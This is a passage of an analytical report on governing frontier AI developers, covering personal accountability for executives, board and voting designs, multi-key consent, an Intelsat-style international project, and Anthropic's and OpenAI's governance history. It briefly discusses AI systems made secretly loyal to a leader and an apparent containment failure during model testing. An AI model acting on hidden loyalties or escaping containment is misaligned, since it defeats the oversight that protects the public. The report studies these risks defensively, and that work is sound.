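Staley took the case to the Upper Tribunal, an independent court, which heard evidence for 14 days. In June 2025 it upheld the ban and found that he had "acted without integrity", according to The Irish Times' *Jes Staley fails to overturn ban over Jeffrey Epstein links* (2025). The tribunal cut the fine to £1.1 million because Barclays had already withheld shares from him.

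The process took nearly six years from the letter. Staley lost his job because of the investigation long before the ban became final. He left Barclays in November 2021, soon after the regulators shared their preliminary findings with him and the bank. In 2018 the regulators had fined him £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower, but let him stay as chief executive.

In the Staley case, the FCA had to compare a letter with some emails, not judge how well he ran Barclays. In 2018 the PRA penalised two executives at a Japanese bank's British subsidiary for failing to tell it about the possible consequences of regulatory action in the United States (Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor*). Candour cases like these need far less technical knowledge than cases about judgment, so they are the easiest part of the regime to transfer to AI. OpenAI's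 board dismissed Altman in 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, but no outside body was responsible for finding out whether the directors were right.

### Why Britain is trimming the regime

About 95% of the firms surveyed for the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) reported a positive effect on individual behaviour. This is weak evidence because, as Reid points out in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, the PRA surveyed only 120 firms, under a tenth of those it regulates, and a bank has an obvious reason to tell its regulator that the rules are working.

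Firms were less positive when the government asked them about costs in 2025. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) reports that large firms complained of thousands of individual assessments every year, and that several respondents called the certificate a formality. Firms also said the prospect of personal accountability put off foreign candidates, particularly Americans. The government and the regulators now want to halve the burden.

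The FCA (2026) brought in only minor changes from April, such as keeping criminal-record checks valid for six months instead of three. Larger changes depend on the Financial Services and Markets Bill, which had passed the House of Lords and was before the Commons in late November 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026). It would remove annual certification from the statute and let firms fill some senior posts by notifying the regulator instead of waiting for approval.

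On October 22, the regulators proposed ending formal certification for about 139,000 people. The FCA estimates its proposals would save firms £229.9 million a year, but accepts that regulators could have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm (EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026)). Some lawyers fear that notification will let in "bad apples", according to Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*.

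Britain is keeping the parts of its Senior Managers and Certification Regime that would matter most at an AI developer. Managers whom firms appoint by notifying the regulator would still have the duty of responsibility and could still be banned. The FCA is also extending the regime to cryptocurrency firms, and was unimpressed by their argument that they are too unusual for it, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026).

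### Signing the accounts and answering the regulator

Two other laws make named executives answerable for narrower things, and neither requires a regulator to approve anyone.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed American company to sign its annual and quarterly reports. They must certify that the report is accurate as far as they know, and that they have evaluated the company's system for getting important information to them. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report risks up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if they did so wilfully.

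Proving what a chief executive knew is difficult. In 2005, Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company with an accounting fraud of about $2.7 billion, became the first chief executive tried under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty, but the jury acquitted him.

American courts can also bar people from running listed companies. In 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission asked a court to bar Elon Musk after he tweeted that he had secured funding to take Tesla private. The two sides settled within days. Musk gave up the chairmanship for three years and paid a $20 million fine but remained chief executive.

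Musk, Zuckerberg and Pichai already sign these certificates, and Dario Amodei must do so now that Anthropic has listed its shares. The certificates protect investors, so they cover a safety problem only if it matters to the company's finances or disclosures. An equivalent for AI might require the chief executive to certify that the company had followed its own safety framework.

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 covers social media, search engines and some AI chatbots. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can demand information from a company and require it to name a senior manager responsible for the answer. If the company ignores the demand or lies, a manager who did not take all reasonable steps to prevent that can go to prison for up to two years. Executives can also be prosecuted if, through their consent or neglect, the company defies certain orders to protect children. The act does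 not make them criminally liable for every harmful post, which keeps the offences clear enough to prove.

### What AI laws ask of named people

The main AI laws impose duties and fines on companies. The table includes a vetoed California bill because it came closest to requiring a personal signature.

| Law or bill | What must the developer do? | Is any executive personally responsible? |
|---|---|---|
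| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents and make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | No; fines of up to $1 million per violation fall on the developer |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Much the same, with faster incident reports | No; fines fall on the developer |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce the serious risks of the most capable models | No; fines fall on the provider, though one based outside the EU must appoint a representative there |
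| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in the US Senate in 2025 | Submit advanced models to a federal testing programme | No; fines of at least $1 million a day would fall on the developer |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Write a safety plan, be able to shut models down and hire outside auditors | In part; the chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign a compliance statement |

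SB 1047 originally required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, which would have exposed the signatory to prosecution. Legislators removed the perjury penalty after the industry objected, but the governor still vetoed the bill. SB 53, its successor, has no signature requirement.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI is closer to the British approach. It asks developers to make particular people or bodies responsible for managing, overseeing and checking serious risks. This resembles a statement of responsibilities, but under the code no regulator approves their appointment or penalises them personally. Congress has not enacted a personal safety duty for AI executives either. In Britain, members of the House of Lords have debated personal liability for executives in cybersecurity, according to SC Media UK's *UK peers debate personal liability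 for executives in cybersecurity bill*.

### What would change at a frontier developer?

Responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face was hard to trace, because several groups of OpenAI staff had each seen warning signs without grasping the whole problem. Under the British regime, one executive's statement would probably have covered the containment of models during testing. A regulator could then have asked whether that executive had set up a reliable way for staff to report such warnings. Not having been told would be a poor defence, because the executive's job included making sure that staff passed the warnings on.

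A ban would also work where a company's own checks do not. SpaceX's directors cannot dismiss Musk without his consent, but a regulator with the powers of Britain's financial regulators could bar him from running xAI however many votes he held. He would still own those votes and could use them to choose a loyal successor. To address this problem, British regulators also vet anyone who acquires 10% or more of a bank, and a regime for AI founders would need something similar.

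Deciding what counts as reasonable steps would be much harder. The PRA could compare Abarca's work with long experience of moving bank computer systems, but AI developers have no comparable body of practice. When OpenAI rated Astra as a Critical risk, its framework did not yet list the safeguards for a Critical model. Even in ordinary finance, AI is making the test harder to apply. According to Simmons & Simmons, the Mills Review, a July 2026 study of AI in consumer finance, found that managers will struggle to show that they had meaningful control as systems act more independently. None of the responses to the review argued for changing the accountability model, but the review concluded that managers need clearer guidance.

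Without agreed standards, a regulator would tend to check whether executives had followed a process, and executives would produce documents to prove it. Some of these documents would be useful, since a written reason for releasing a model is better than none. But staff might also stop writing down their doubts if those doubts could end a superior's career. The people who best understand the risks might refuse the job of controlling them, as some American bankers avoid London.

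The most serious objection is that a government could use the test to influence who runs a lab. Chinese officials can already pressure founders without such a test, but one would give a democratic government a respectable way to do the same. "Integrity" and "competence" are open to interpretation, so an administration might use them to declare a chief executive unfit soon after the company turned down a military contract.

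British law guards against this with written notices and a right to go to the tribunal, which Staley used. The protection is weaker before appointment, because a candidate who withdraws after a discouraging conversation leaves no decision to appeal. The FCA had 1,101 withdrawals and three refusals. Most of the withdrawals may have been proper, but outsiders cannot tell whether they were.

An AI regime could therefore leave out approval before appointment, at least at first, and keep the written responsibilities, a personal duty to be honest with the regulator and a ban that only a court could impose. This would give a government less influence over appointments, and investigators could enforce the duty of honesty before anyone had settled what safe training requires. But a court would usually act only after the damage was done. If Staley's case is a guide, a final ruling could take years,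 and a frontier developer might release several generations of models in that time.

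## Which designs would spread authority over a frontier developer more widely?

A regulator may need years to ban an executive, so several proposals would divide authority before anyone misuses it. Some would change a company's internal workings, others would change who holds the votes, and the most ambitious would put several governments in charge of the most serious decisions. The best evidence is on directors elected by employees, and it suggests that they change little and do little harm.

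The same questions apply to every design: who appoints the people with power, what information they can see, what decisions they can stop, who can change the rules, how the company's leaders might gain control of the arrangement, and what harm deadlock or delay would cause.

### Staff, publication and promises

The cheapest proposal is to give existing overseers their own staff. OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trust both depend heavily on what managers tell them. Some AI safety researchers want a member of Anthropic's alignment team to work for the trustees, own no Anthropic stock and be protected from being fired by the company. They also want at least one full-time trustee. Twenty investigators at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year, less than 0.01% of the OpenAI Foundation's holding. Anthropic's trust has no such wealth, so the company would have to pay, and its charter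 would need to fix the amount so that managers could not cut it during a dispute.

Defenders of the trust reply that part-time boards work this way in many organisations, and that outsiders underestimate how long it takes to find a good director. This is a fair answer to complaints about empty seats, but a less convincing one to complaints about limited information, because most boards can also rely on auditors.

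Publishing the documents that set out everyone's powers, as Anthropic did with its trust agreement in October 2026, is even easier. It doesn't stop leaders from breaking or rewriting the rules, but it lets staff, journalists and investors notice when they do. Leaders can still weaken this check by wording the documents vaguely.

A chief executive could also promise in advance not to fight a dismissal. Some researchers want Dario Amodei to tell staff that he would not fight the board or the trust if they tried to remove him, and that employees should not do so for him. No court would enforce this promise, but it would weaken his main source of practical power, which is staff loyalty. It would not bind investors or suppliers, so Microsoft could still have offered jobs to OpenAI's staff in 2023 even if Altman had made such a promise.

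### Directors elected by employees

Employees could elect some of the directors, as they do in Germany. Two US Senate bills would have let workers at larger companies elect part of the board, a third of directors under the Reward Work Act and 40% under the Accountable Capitalism Act.

*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2020) uses a change in German law to test the effects of worker directors. Until 1994, almost every German stock corporation had to give workers at least a third of the seats on its supervisory board, which appoints, monitors and dismisses the executives. Legislators then abolished this rule for corporations founded on or after August 10, 1994, unless they had more than 500 employees, but kept it for older ones. The study compares corporations founded in the two years before the cutoff with those founded in the two years after. As a check, it makes the same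 comparison among limited liability companies, whose rules did not change.

Worker directors had no clear effect on wages. Estimates ranged from 0.4% to 2.3% higher pay for comparable workers, and the researchers could rule out a rise above about 4%. Companies with worker directors had, if anything, more fixed capital, and each worker produced 2% to 8% more value, although economists had warned in the 1970s that workers with board seats would drain a company's assets and scare off investors. Jäger and Schoefer (2026), in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, describe similar results from Finland, which introduced worker directors in 1991, and from large French companies after 2015. They think the effects are small partly because worker directors are nearly always a minority, so the shareholders' directors can outvote them.

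The German study did not measure whether worker directors made boards more willing to dismiss executives or stop dangerous products. Most of the companies it covered had fewer than 500 employees, and their workers had different incentives from those of AI researchers. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains that people who live on a salary tend to prefer a stable company, because they could lose their jobs if a gamble failed. Employees with valuable stock gain a lot if a gamble succeeds, and AI researchers can easily find other work if it fails.

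At OpenAI in 2023, employee directors might well have voted to keep Altman, since so many staff signed the letter supporting him. But German workers elect their directors by secret ballot, and a secret ballot at OpenAI would have helped to test Helen Toner's claim that many employees supported Altman out of fear. Employee directors could also have warned the board how staff would react. Anthropic gives employees a limited vote, but it has not announced any board seats for them to fill.

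### Consent from several people

Some decisions may be too dangerous for one person to take, such as removing a model's safeguards or changing whom it obeys. In their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that a leader could secretly make AI systems loyal to them, or reserve the strongest systems for a small group. They recommend that developers' written rules for model behaviour include a ban on helping anyone seize power. Independent teams would test whether models follow those rules and search for hidden loyalties. Developers would also tell outsiders how they use their computing power and what their models can do, and would give more than one group access to the most powerful capabilities.

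A company could back up such rules with a technical lock that opens only when several people use their keys. If n people hold keys and k of them must agree, a leader needs to win over k people, while any n − k + 1 can block the decision. With five keyholders and three needed, any three can approve a step or block it. If all five must agree, the leader has to persuade everyone, but one person with a grudge can halt the work.

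It makes sense to require many people to approve a dangerous step but only a few to stop one. These people also need some independence, because a chief executive who hires, pays and can dismiss all of them probably still controls the decision.

### Changes in who holds the votes

A public body could appoint some of a developer's directors. The United States did something similar in 1962, when Congress set up COMSAT, a private company, to help build a global satellite network. Communications carriers owned half of its shares and the general public owned the other half. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), each group had six representatives on the board, and the president appointed three more directors. Those three could decide a vote if the other twelve split evenly. On a seven-member board like Anthropic's, even one public director could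 break a tie among the other six.

Public directors would see the same papers as other board members and could question managers in person. They could block a decision only by winning other directors' votes, and a president might appoint loyalists or people close to the industry. Fixed terms and legislative approval would make such appointments harder, but might leave seats empty for months.

A government could hold a golden share with a veto over certain decisions. The US government obtained one in U.S. Steel in June 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company. It lets the president block moves such as relocating the headquarters or closing certain plants. A similar share in a frontier developer would need to cover different decisions, such as removing a safety committee's powers or starting a training run above a stated size. But a president could use the veto to demand favours.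 This would be harder if three holders, such as a government, a foundation and the company's employees, shared the veto and two of them had to agree to use it.

Time limits on founders' extra votes are a milder reform. The proposals at Meta would phase out Zuckerberg's extra votes within seven years. If every share at Meta's 2026 meeting had carried one vote, Class B shareholders would have cast about 18% of the votes instead of 69%. Page and Brin would go from about 53% of Alphabet's votes to roughly 11% if their shares had one vote each and Class C shares still had none. Musk would keep about 42% of SpaceX's votes but lose the job protection that Class B shares give him.

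The main argument for a time limit on founders' extra votes is accountability, since the research on company value is inconclusive. A seven-year limit that began when SpaceX listed in June 2026 would leave Musk's extra votes in place until 2033, which is a long time in AI. The limit would also need a rule that stops founders from using those votes to extend it.

### Shared control by several states

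Under the Intelsat model, governments rather than companies would make the most important decisions. Intelsat was the international organisation that owned the satellite network COMSAT managed. In the Forethought report, William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar say they think it shows how the United States could lead a project to build AGI while giving its allies real influence. They do not claim that such a project is desirable.

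Intelsat's members had votes in proportion to their use of the system. The United States started with 60.1% under the interim agreements of 1964, and its share could never fall below 50.5%, so it could block anything. But 14 kinds of important decision also needed 12.5 percentage points from other members, about 31% of their initial votes. After 60 days of deadlock over certain matters, such as budgets and launches, 8.5 points were enough. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5, so the European members could delay a launch but not block it. In practice, the members took most decisions unanimously.

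MacAskill applied this model to AI in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a draft whose details he expects to be wrong. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. All members would stop frontier training outside the project. The project would then hire one or more companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI.

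The United States would have 52% of the votes and could settle most questions alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founding members. Those decisions include what values to give the AI, whether to deploy it and whether to release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Each founding member would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and six would have to agree to unlock them. The leaders of all nine would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres.

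The two-thirds vote may be a weaker check than it seems. Companies and non-founding members could buy 23% of the equity, but only countries would vote. If companies bought all of that 23% and their shares were left out of the vote total, the US share of the vote would rise from 52% to 52/77, or about 68%. The United States could then reach two-thirds alone, and the only remaining check would be the need for five other founders to consent.

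Under this plan, someone like Altman or Amodei would run a contractor that takes instructions from governments. The contractor might still control what those governments know, since officials from nine countries would understand a training run less well than the contractor's engineers. MacAskill worries that the plan could lead to bureaucracy and bad decisions, and could concentrate too much power in one project. He still tentatively prefers it to the alternatives, partly because a project without close rivals could pause for a few months at a dangerous moment.

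Intelsat's deadlock rule would suit an AI project badly, because it made it easier to go ahead after 60 days. Waiting usually just delayed a satellite, but it could prevent a disaster if members disagree about whether an AI model is safe. An AI project modeled on Intelsat would also be harder to set up, because AGI would have greater military value than communications satellites and private companies already own most of the chips.

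Some people would rather keep development in companies and encourage investors in many countries to buy shares in them, under government rules. This would be quicker to arrange, but scattered small shareholders would have little influence as long as founders kept their extra votes.

### The designs compared

| Design | Who appoints? | What can they see? | What can they stop? | Who can change the rules? | How might leaders capture it? | What would deadlock or delay cost? |
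|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers with their own staff | The overseers hire the staff | Whatever their terms of access allow | Only what the overseers can already stop | The company, unless the charter protects the budget | Cut the budget or restrict access | Little |
| Published governance documents | Nobody | The rules, but not what happens inside | Nothing directly | Whoever can amend the documents | Use vague wording | Almost nothing |
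| A leader's advance promise | Nobody | Nothing new | The leader's own resistance to a dismissal | The leader | Let allies organise a revolt | A mistaken dismissal is harder to reverse |
| Employee-elected directors | Employees | Board papers and daily work | Nothing alone while they are a minority | Legislators, or whoever can amend the charter | Influence staff through pay and promotion | Low while they are a minority |
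| Several people's consent | Depends on the rules; safest if not the chief executive | The decision they must approve | That decision | The board, unless the charter or a law prevents it | Choose loyal keyholders | High in an emergency |
| Public-interest directors | A government or public body | Board papers | Only what other directors help them stop | Legislators, or whoever can amend the charter | Lobby for friendly appointments | Low unless they hold the deciding vote |
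| Golden share | A government or several holders | Only what the share's terms entitle them to | Listed decisions | The holders must usually agree | Win over the holders | High if a holder uses the veto to bargain |
| Time limit on extra votes | Shareholders elect the board | Nothing new | Nothing directly, but shareholders can replace the board later | Whoever can amend the charter, often the founder | Extend the limit before it ends | Years of waiting |
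| Intelsat-style project | Member states | What contractors report and inspectors find | Deployment, release of weights and changes to the AI's values | Member states, by treaty | Control information as contractors | High if a rival outside the project catches up |

Within months and without any new law, a willing company could hire staff for its overseers, publish its documents and obtain a promise from its leader. These steps would help in almost any dispute.

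The power to change the rules matters most at companies with a controlling founder. Musk at SpaceX and Zuckerberg at Meta could usually reverse any reform they had accepted, unless the reversal required an outsider's consent. Only a law, a stock-exchange rule or a share with a veto held by someone else could reliably bind them. A law could require several people's consent before anyone removes a model's safeguards, and inspectors could check the controls that enforce this.

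### What the voting rules leave out

Some legal scholars doubt that better voting rules would protect a developer's mission. Their argument starts with "amoral drift", a term the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use for the way listed companies shed their social commitments.

Suppose a bidder offers a shareholder $1,000 more than her stock is worth and plans to raise profits by dropping safety precautions. She would give up $50,000 to prevent the resulting harm. But if her shares have a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the takeover, refusing the offer is worth only 5 cents to her. She sells, and so do other shareholders with the same values. Directors who expect this may drop the precautions themselves to keep bidders away.

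OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves against this kind of shareholder pressure, but *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that they remained exposed to a larger danger. They paid employees and technology companies partly in stock, which created "superstakeholders" who want profits as much as investors do and can also cripple the company by leaving. OpenAI's staff and Microsoft, for example, were able to bring Altman back without any votes.

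The Harvard chapter considers giving employees more shares after three years if the company meets its safety goals, and fewer if it has accidents. An outside body such as Anthropic's trust would measure the results, because a board that had stopped prioritizing the mission could manipulate them. But some dangers would appear only after the three years, and employees might hide accidents that would reduce their pay.

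A company could also raise money with unusual debt and use it to pay staff and suppliers in cash instead of stock. One option is a bond that the company doesn't have to repay if it meets its social goals. Another is a cheap loan that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which would dilute the shares of everyone who had pushed them to do so. Finding enough lenders who care about the mission is difficult. Anthropic may find it easier now that it is listed and can reach ordinary investors, but its costs are enormous.

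Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter object on behalf of investors, comparing AI developers to Ben & Jerry's. In an abstract posted on LexBlog, they say the ice-cream maker's "self-appointed" guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. Fortune reports that Fried also argues OpenAI's 2025 restructuring left the underlying problem unsolved. But one company is weak evidence, and Denmark's self-appointing foundations have a much better record. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, however, those foundations share investors' losses from bad decisions.

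Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, was the first to apply the idea of amoral drift to AI companies. He thinks good corporate governance can help during a transition, but catastrophic risks require controls like those on nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens. The Harvard chapter quotes him as writing that "the government should quickly recognize its inevitable role in AI safety".

A company that adopts safeguards alone may lose ground to competitors, because employees and investors who doubt the dangers can move to a developer with fewer restrictions and higher returns. A law requiring the same safeguards of every developer in a country would remove much of that disadvantage, though it would not bind developers abroad.

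## Is it better to trust good leaders or to bind them?

Until a law restrains every developer, each company's leaders largely decide how far to restrain themselves. Some people think good leaders need room to use their judgment, while others want even the best leaders to accept checks they cannot later remove. Anthropic's conduct in 2026 offers evidence for both views. In February the company dropped a promise to pause, and in November it chose to delay its next model.

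### The case for discretion

If a new model would earn billions but might be dangerous, directors who need shareholders' votes have a reason to release it, while a founder whom nobody can vote out can give up the money and wait.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. If he is right, a careful leader at the frontier could make the whole industry safer. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies then take much more interest in those practices. A leader who needed permission for every costly precaution would find it harder to set such an example. Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but he is not a neutral judge of that.

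Leaders also know more than outside directors and can act faster. A chief executive who talks to researchers every day may hear of a problem weeks before the next board meeting, and can stop a training run that afternoon.

Rules written in advance can fail when the facts change. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic (2026) later reported that the levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended. Anthropic also cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged the strictest standard for protecting a model's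 weights "currently not possible", so a company bound to meet that standard would have to stop work or break its commitment.

### The case for binding

A careful leader and one who only sounds careful may behave alike until caution requires a sacrifice. Amodei writes that if Anthropic came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". He may well mean it, but he would help decide whether the evidence justified that belief, and he has spent more than a decade working on AI. Even an honest person in his position would have a strong motive to find the evidence unconvincing.

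Incentives change too. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion when it listed. Stopping would therefore cost its founders and staff far more than it would have in the company's early years. Legal powers can also outlast the people who inspired them, so investors who trust a founder with most of the votes may later find a successor using the same powers.

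One reason to agree on a check early is that a leader who expects to behave well gives up little by accepting a veto over reckless decisions. Once a dispute has begun, the leader knows exactly which decision the veto would block and has more reason to resist it.

However, overseers' intentions are as hard to verify as leaders' are, and a bad board could dismiss a good chief executive. Binding leaders therefore makes sense only if the overseers also answer to someone, or if several of them have to agree.

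### What OpenAI's founders feared in 2017

OpenAI's founders had this argument in September 2017 while negotiating over a new for-profit company. Elon Musk wanted to own more than half of the equity and be chief executive, according to OpenAI (2024), which published the founders' emails while he was suing it. OpenAI chose which emails to include, but ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes the most important passage from the court case.

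Musk planned to appoint four directors, with Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman and Sam Altman holding three more seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He expected the board to grow to perhaps 16 people, leaving him a quarter of the votes. In his experience, boards of good, smart people were reasonable and almost never split so closely that one vote mattered.

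The plan had a serious flaw because it would have let Musk keep control if he changed his mind about giving it up. Adding a director would have required the consent of all but one of the existing directors. On a board of seven, two of Musk's four appointees could therefore have blocked any new director and preserved his majority.

Sutskever and Brockman objected by email on September 20, because they feared that as the company approached AGI, Musk would keep "absolute control of the company despite current intent to the contrary". They worried that he might change his mind, even if he was sincere. Musk had told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power, but they replied that a company on track to build AGI would matter more than any individual. Musk answered nine minutes later that he had had enough.

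In the same email, they told Altman that they could not fully trust his judgment because his reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing. They also admitted that they had not pressed Musk about control because they were thinking about what their own shares might be worth in two or three years. They worried a great deal about an AI dictatorship and still nearly agreed to a structure that allowed one, which is good evidence that sincere concern is not enough.

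Altman later publicly accepted the case for binding leaders. In a June 2023 interview with Bloomberg, he said that people should not trust any one person with this technology and that it was important that OpenAI's board could fire him. The board did so five months later, and he was back within days. He was right about the board's formal power, but saying so required no sacrifice from him and didn't prepare the staff to accept his dismissal. As Musk had predicted, the staff's threat to leave proved very powerful, but instead of restraining the chief executive, they used it to get him reinstated.

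### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic described its 2023 policy as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many people took this as a promise to pause if necessary. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that a footnote always allowed exceptions. At first the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic’s danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

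The third version, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the implied promise to pause. It also turned some of the strictest safeguards, including protection against hostile states stealing model weights, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had. It promised to publish an assessment of its models' risks every three to six months and a list of safety goals, which it said were not "hard commitments".

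Anthropic's main reason was that if it paused alone, less careful developers might take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Anthropic added that governments had acted slowly and that no company could meet the highest standards by itself.

The Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* describes the danger in this reasoning. When one developer loosens its commitments, development speeds up, which gives other developers more reason to loosen theirs.

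Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. If it had left the promise in place and relied on the exception, it would have had a reason to play down the risk its models added. They concluded that being honest about the limits of a promise was better than keeping one the company would not follow.

That is a fair defence of Anthropic's honesty in February, but it also implies that the old promise was weak. Anthropic wrote the policy and could rewrite it without any outsider's consent. By late May 2026 it had issued eight versions in under three years. The episode is therefore little evidence of whether binding rules work, because the policy never bound Anthropic as a law or a veto would have. A binding rule might have prevented the change, but it might also have stopped the company's work over an ambiguous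 biology test.

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised a public statement against the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first", and that it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges". It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, including Oliver Hart, one of the economists behind the idea of amoral drift, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI.

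"Quietly" is unfair, because Anthropic announced February's change and explained it at length. The signatories also disagree about almost everything else in AI, so their number is weak evidence of what Anthropic should do instead. A remark by Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, is a better argument for binding leaders. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, quotes him on the danger of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good", which even an honest company could do.

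Twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to protect its weights better and improve its alignment. He said no safety incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, mostly from the teams that build its models. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

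The delay is evidence for trusting leaders' discretion, since Anthropic slowed down even after giving up its promise to do so. But it was an easy test of whether the founders are protected from investors, because the shares rose about 7% on the news. Anthropic also set the standard for resuming, and in January it will judge whether it has met that standard.

Amodei also wants a law that would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days on its own, less than a quarter of that time. This supports his view that competition limits what one company can do. It also suggests that the public should not rely on leaders who believe in restraint to adopt all the restraint they recommend.

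### Does founder control get worse with age?

Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Single-class technology companies have trailed comparable stocks by 2.4 percentage points over their first three years, while dual-class ones have comfortably beaten theirs.

Those figures don't prove that founders run companies better. Returns depend on the starting price, so if investors pay less for shares with few votes, later returns can look good even when the company is no better managed. Three years is also too short to show what happens when a founder stays in control for decades.

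Studies covering longer periods are less favourable to founder control. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* that dual-class companies tended to start with higher valuations than similar single-class companies, but the advantage faded as they aged. In 2018 Robert Jackson, then a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission, reported that seven or more years after listing, companies whose founders' extra votes never expired were worth less than those whose extra votes had a time limit. A likely explanation is that a founder's vision matters most when the business is new. But companies that accept a time limit may also be better run in other ways, so the limit may not explain the whole difference.

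This pattern is worrying for AI, even though the studies measure value rather than safety. If models keep getting more powerful, a developer's most serious decisions will come late, when founder control seems to help least. Founders may also have little money at stake by then, especially at Anthropic, where they have promised to give away most of their stock. That would reduce the temptation to release a dangerous model for profit, but also how much they would lose if the company did badly.

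### Limits on time and on grave decisions

Founders could have broad discretion for a limited period. Anthropic's Class F share lapses if too few founders remain, which helps protect against an unsuitable successor but not against a change in the founders themselves. A fixed expiry date would deal with both problems, but the most dangerous decisions might come before it.

Another compromise is to leave leaders free in ordinary business and require consent for a few serious decisions. Altman suggested this in November 2015, before OpenAI's launch. He told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity, and that researchers' employment contracts would mention the rule.

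Anthropic's 2026 policy contains a narrower version. According to Williams and Freund, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a risk report if Anthropic decides to go ahead partly because its model adds little to the existing risk. A check is sensible here because "others are doing it anyway" is a tempting argument for a company under pressure. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could also require board approval before releasing any model above a set capability level.

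It is hard to decide when such a rule should apply. If managers judge whether a model is dangerous enough to need consent, they have a reason to say that it isn't. A measure that outsiders can check, such as the computing power used in training, is harder to evade but would sometimes cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

### Protection from investors or from overseers?

The best argument for founders' discretion is that it protects them from investors who want profit at any risk. Founders need secure votes to refuse a profitable release, but they can do that without the power to remove the people who oversee them, such as a director who asks for a delay.

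Founders' shares often provide both kinds of protection, as Zuckerberg's do at Meta. Anthropic's Class F share shields the company from investors, but it also shields the founders' three directors. The trust's Class T share also limits investors' power, without giving it to the people who run the company. Anthropic could keep most of its protection from investors without giving its founders a majority of the general vote, for example by letting the trust elect all the directors.

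The case for giving leaders discretion is also mostly about leaders who hold back. If overseers could veto a dangerous step but not order one, a cautious founder could still slow down without their consent.

Anthropic's argument about competition is the best objection to such a veto, since delay could let a less careful developer take the lead. Overseers would have to weigh that risk and might misjudge it. But fear of a rival can also persuade leaders that they should have more power. In 2017 Musk worried that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create an AI dictatorship. Sutskever and Brockman shared his fear, and saw it as a reason not to build a company in which Musk could do the same.
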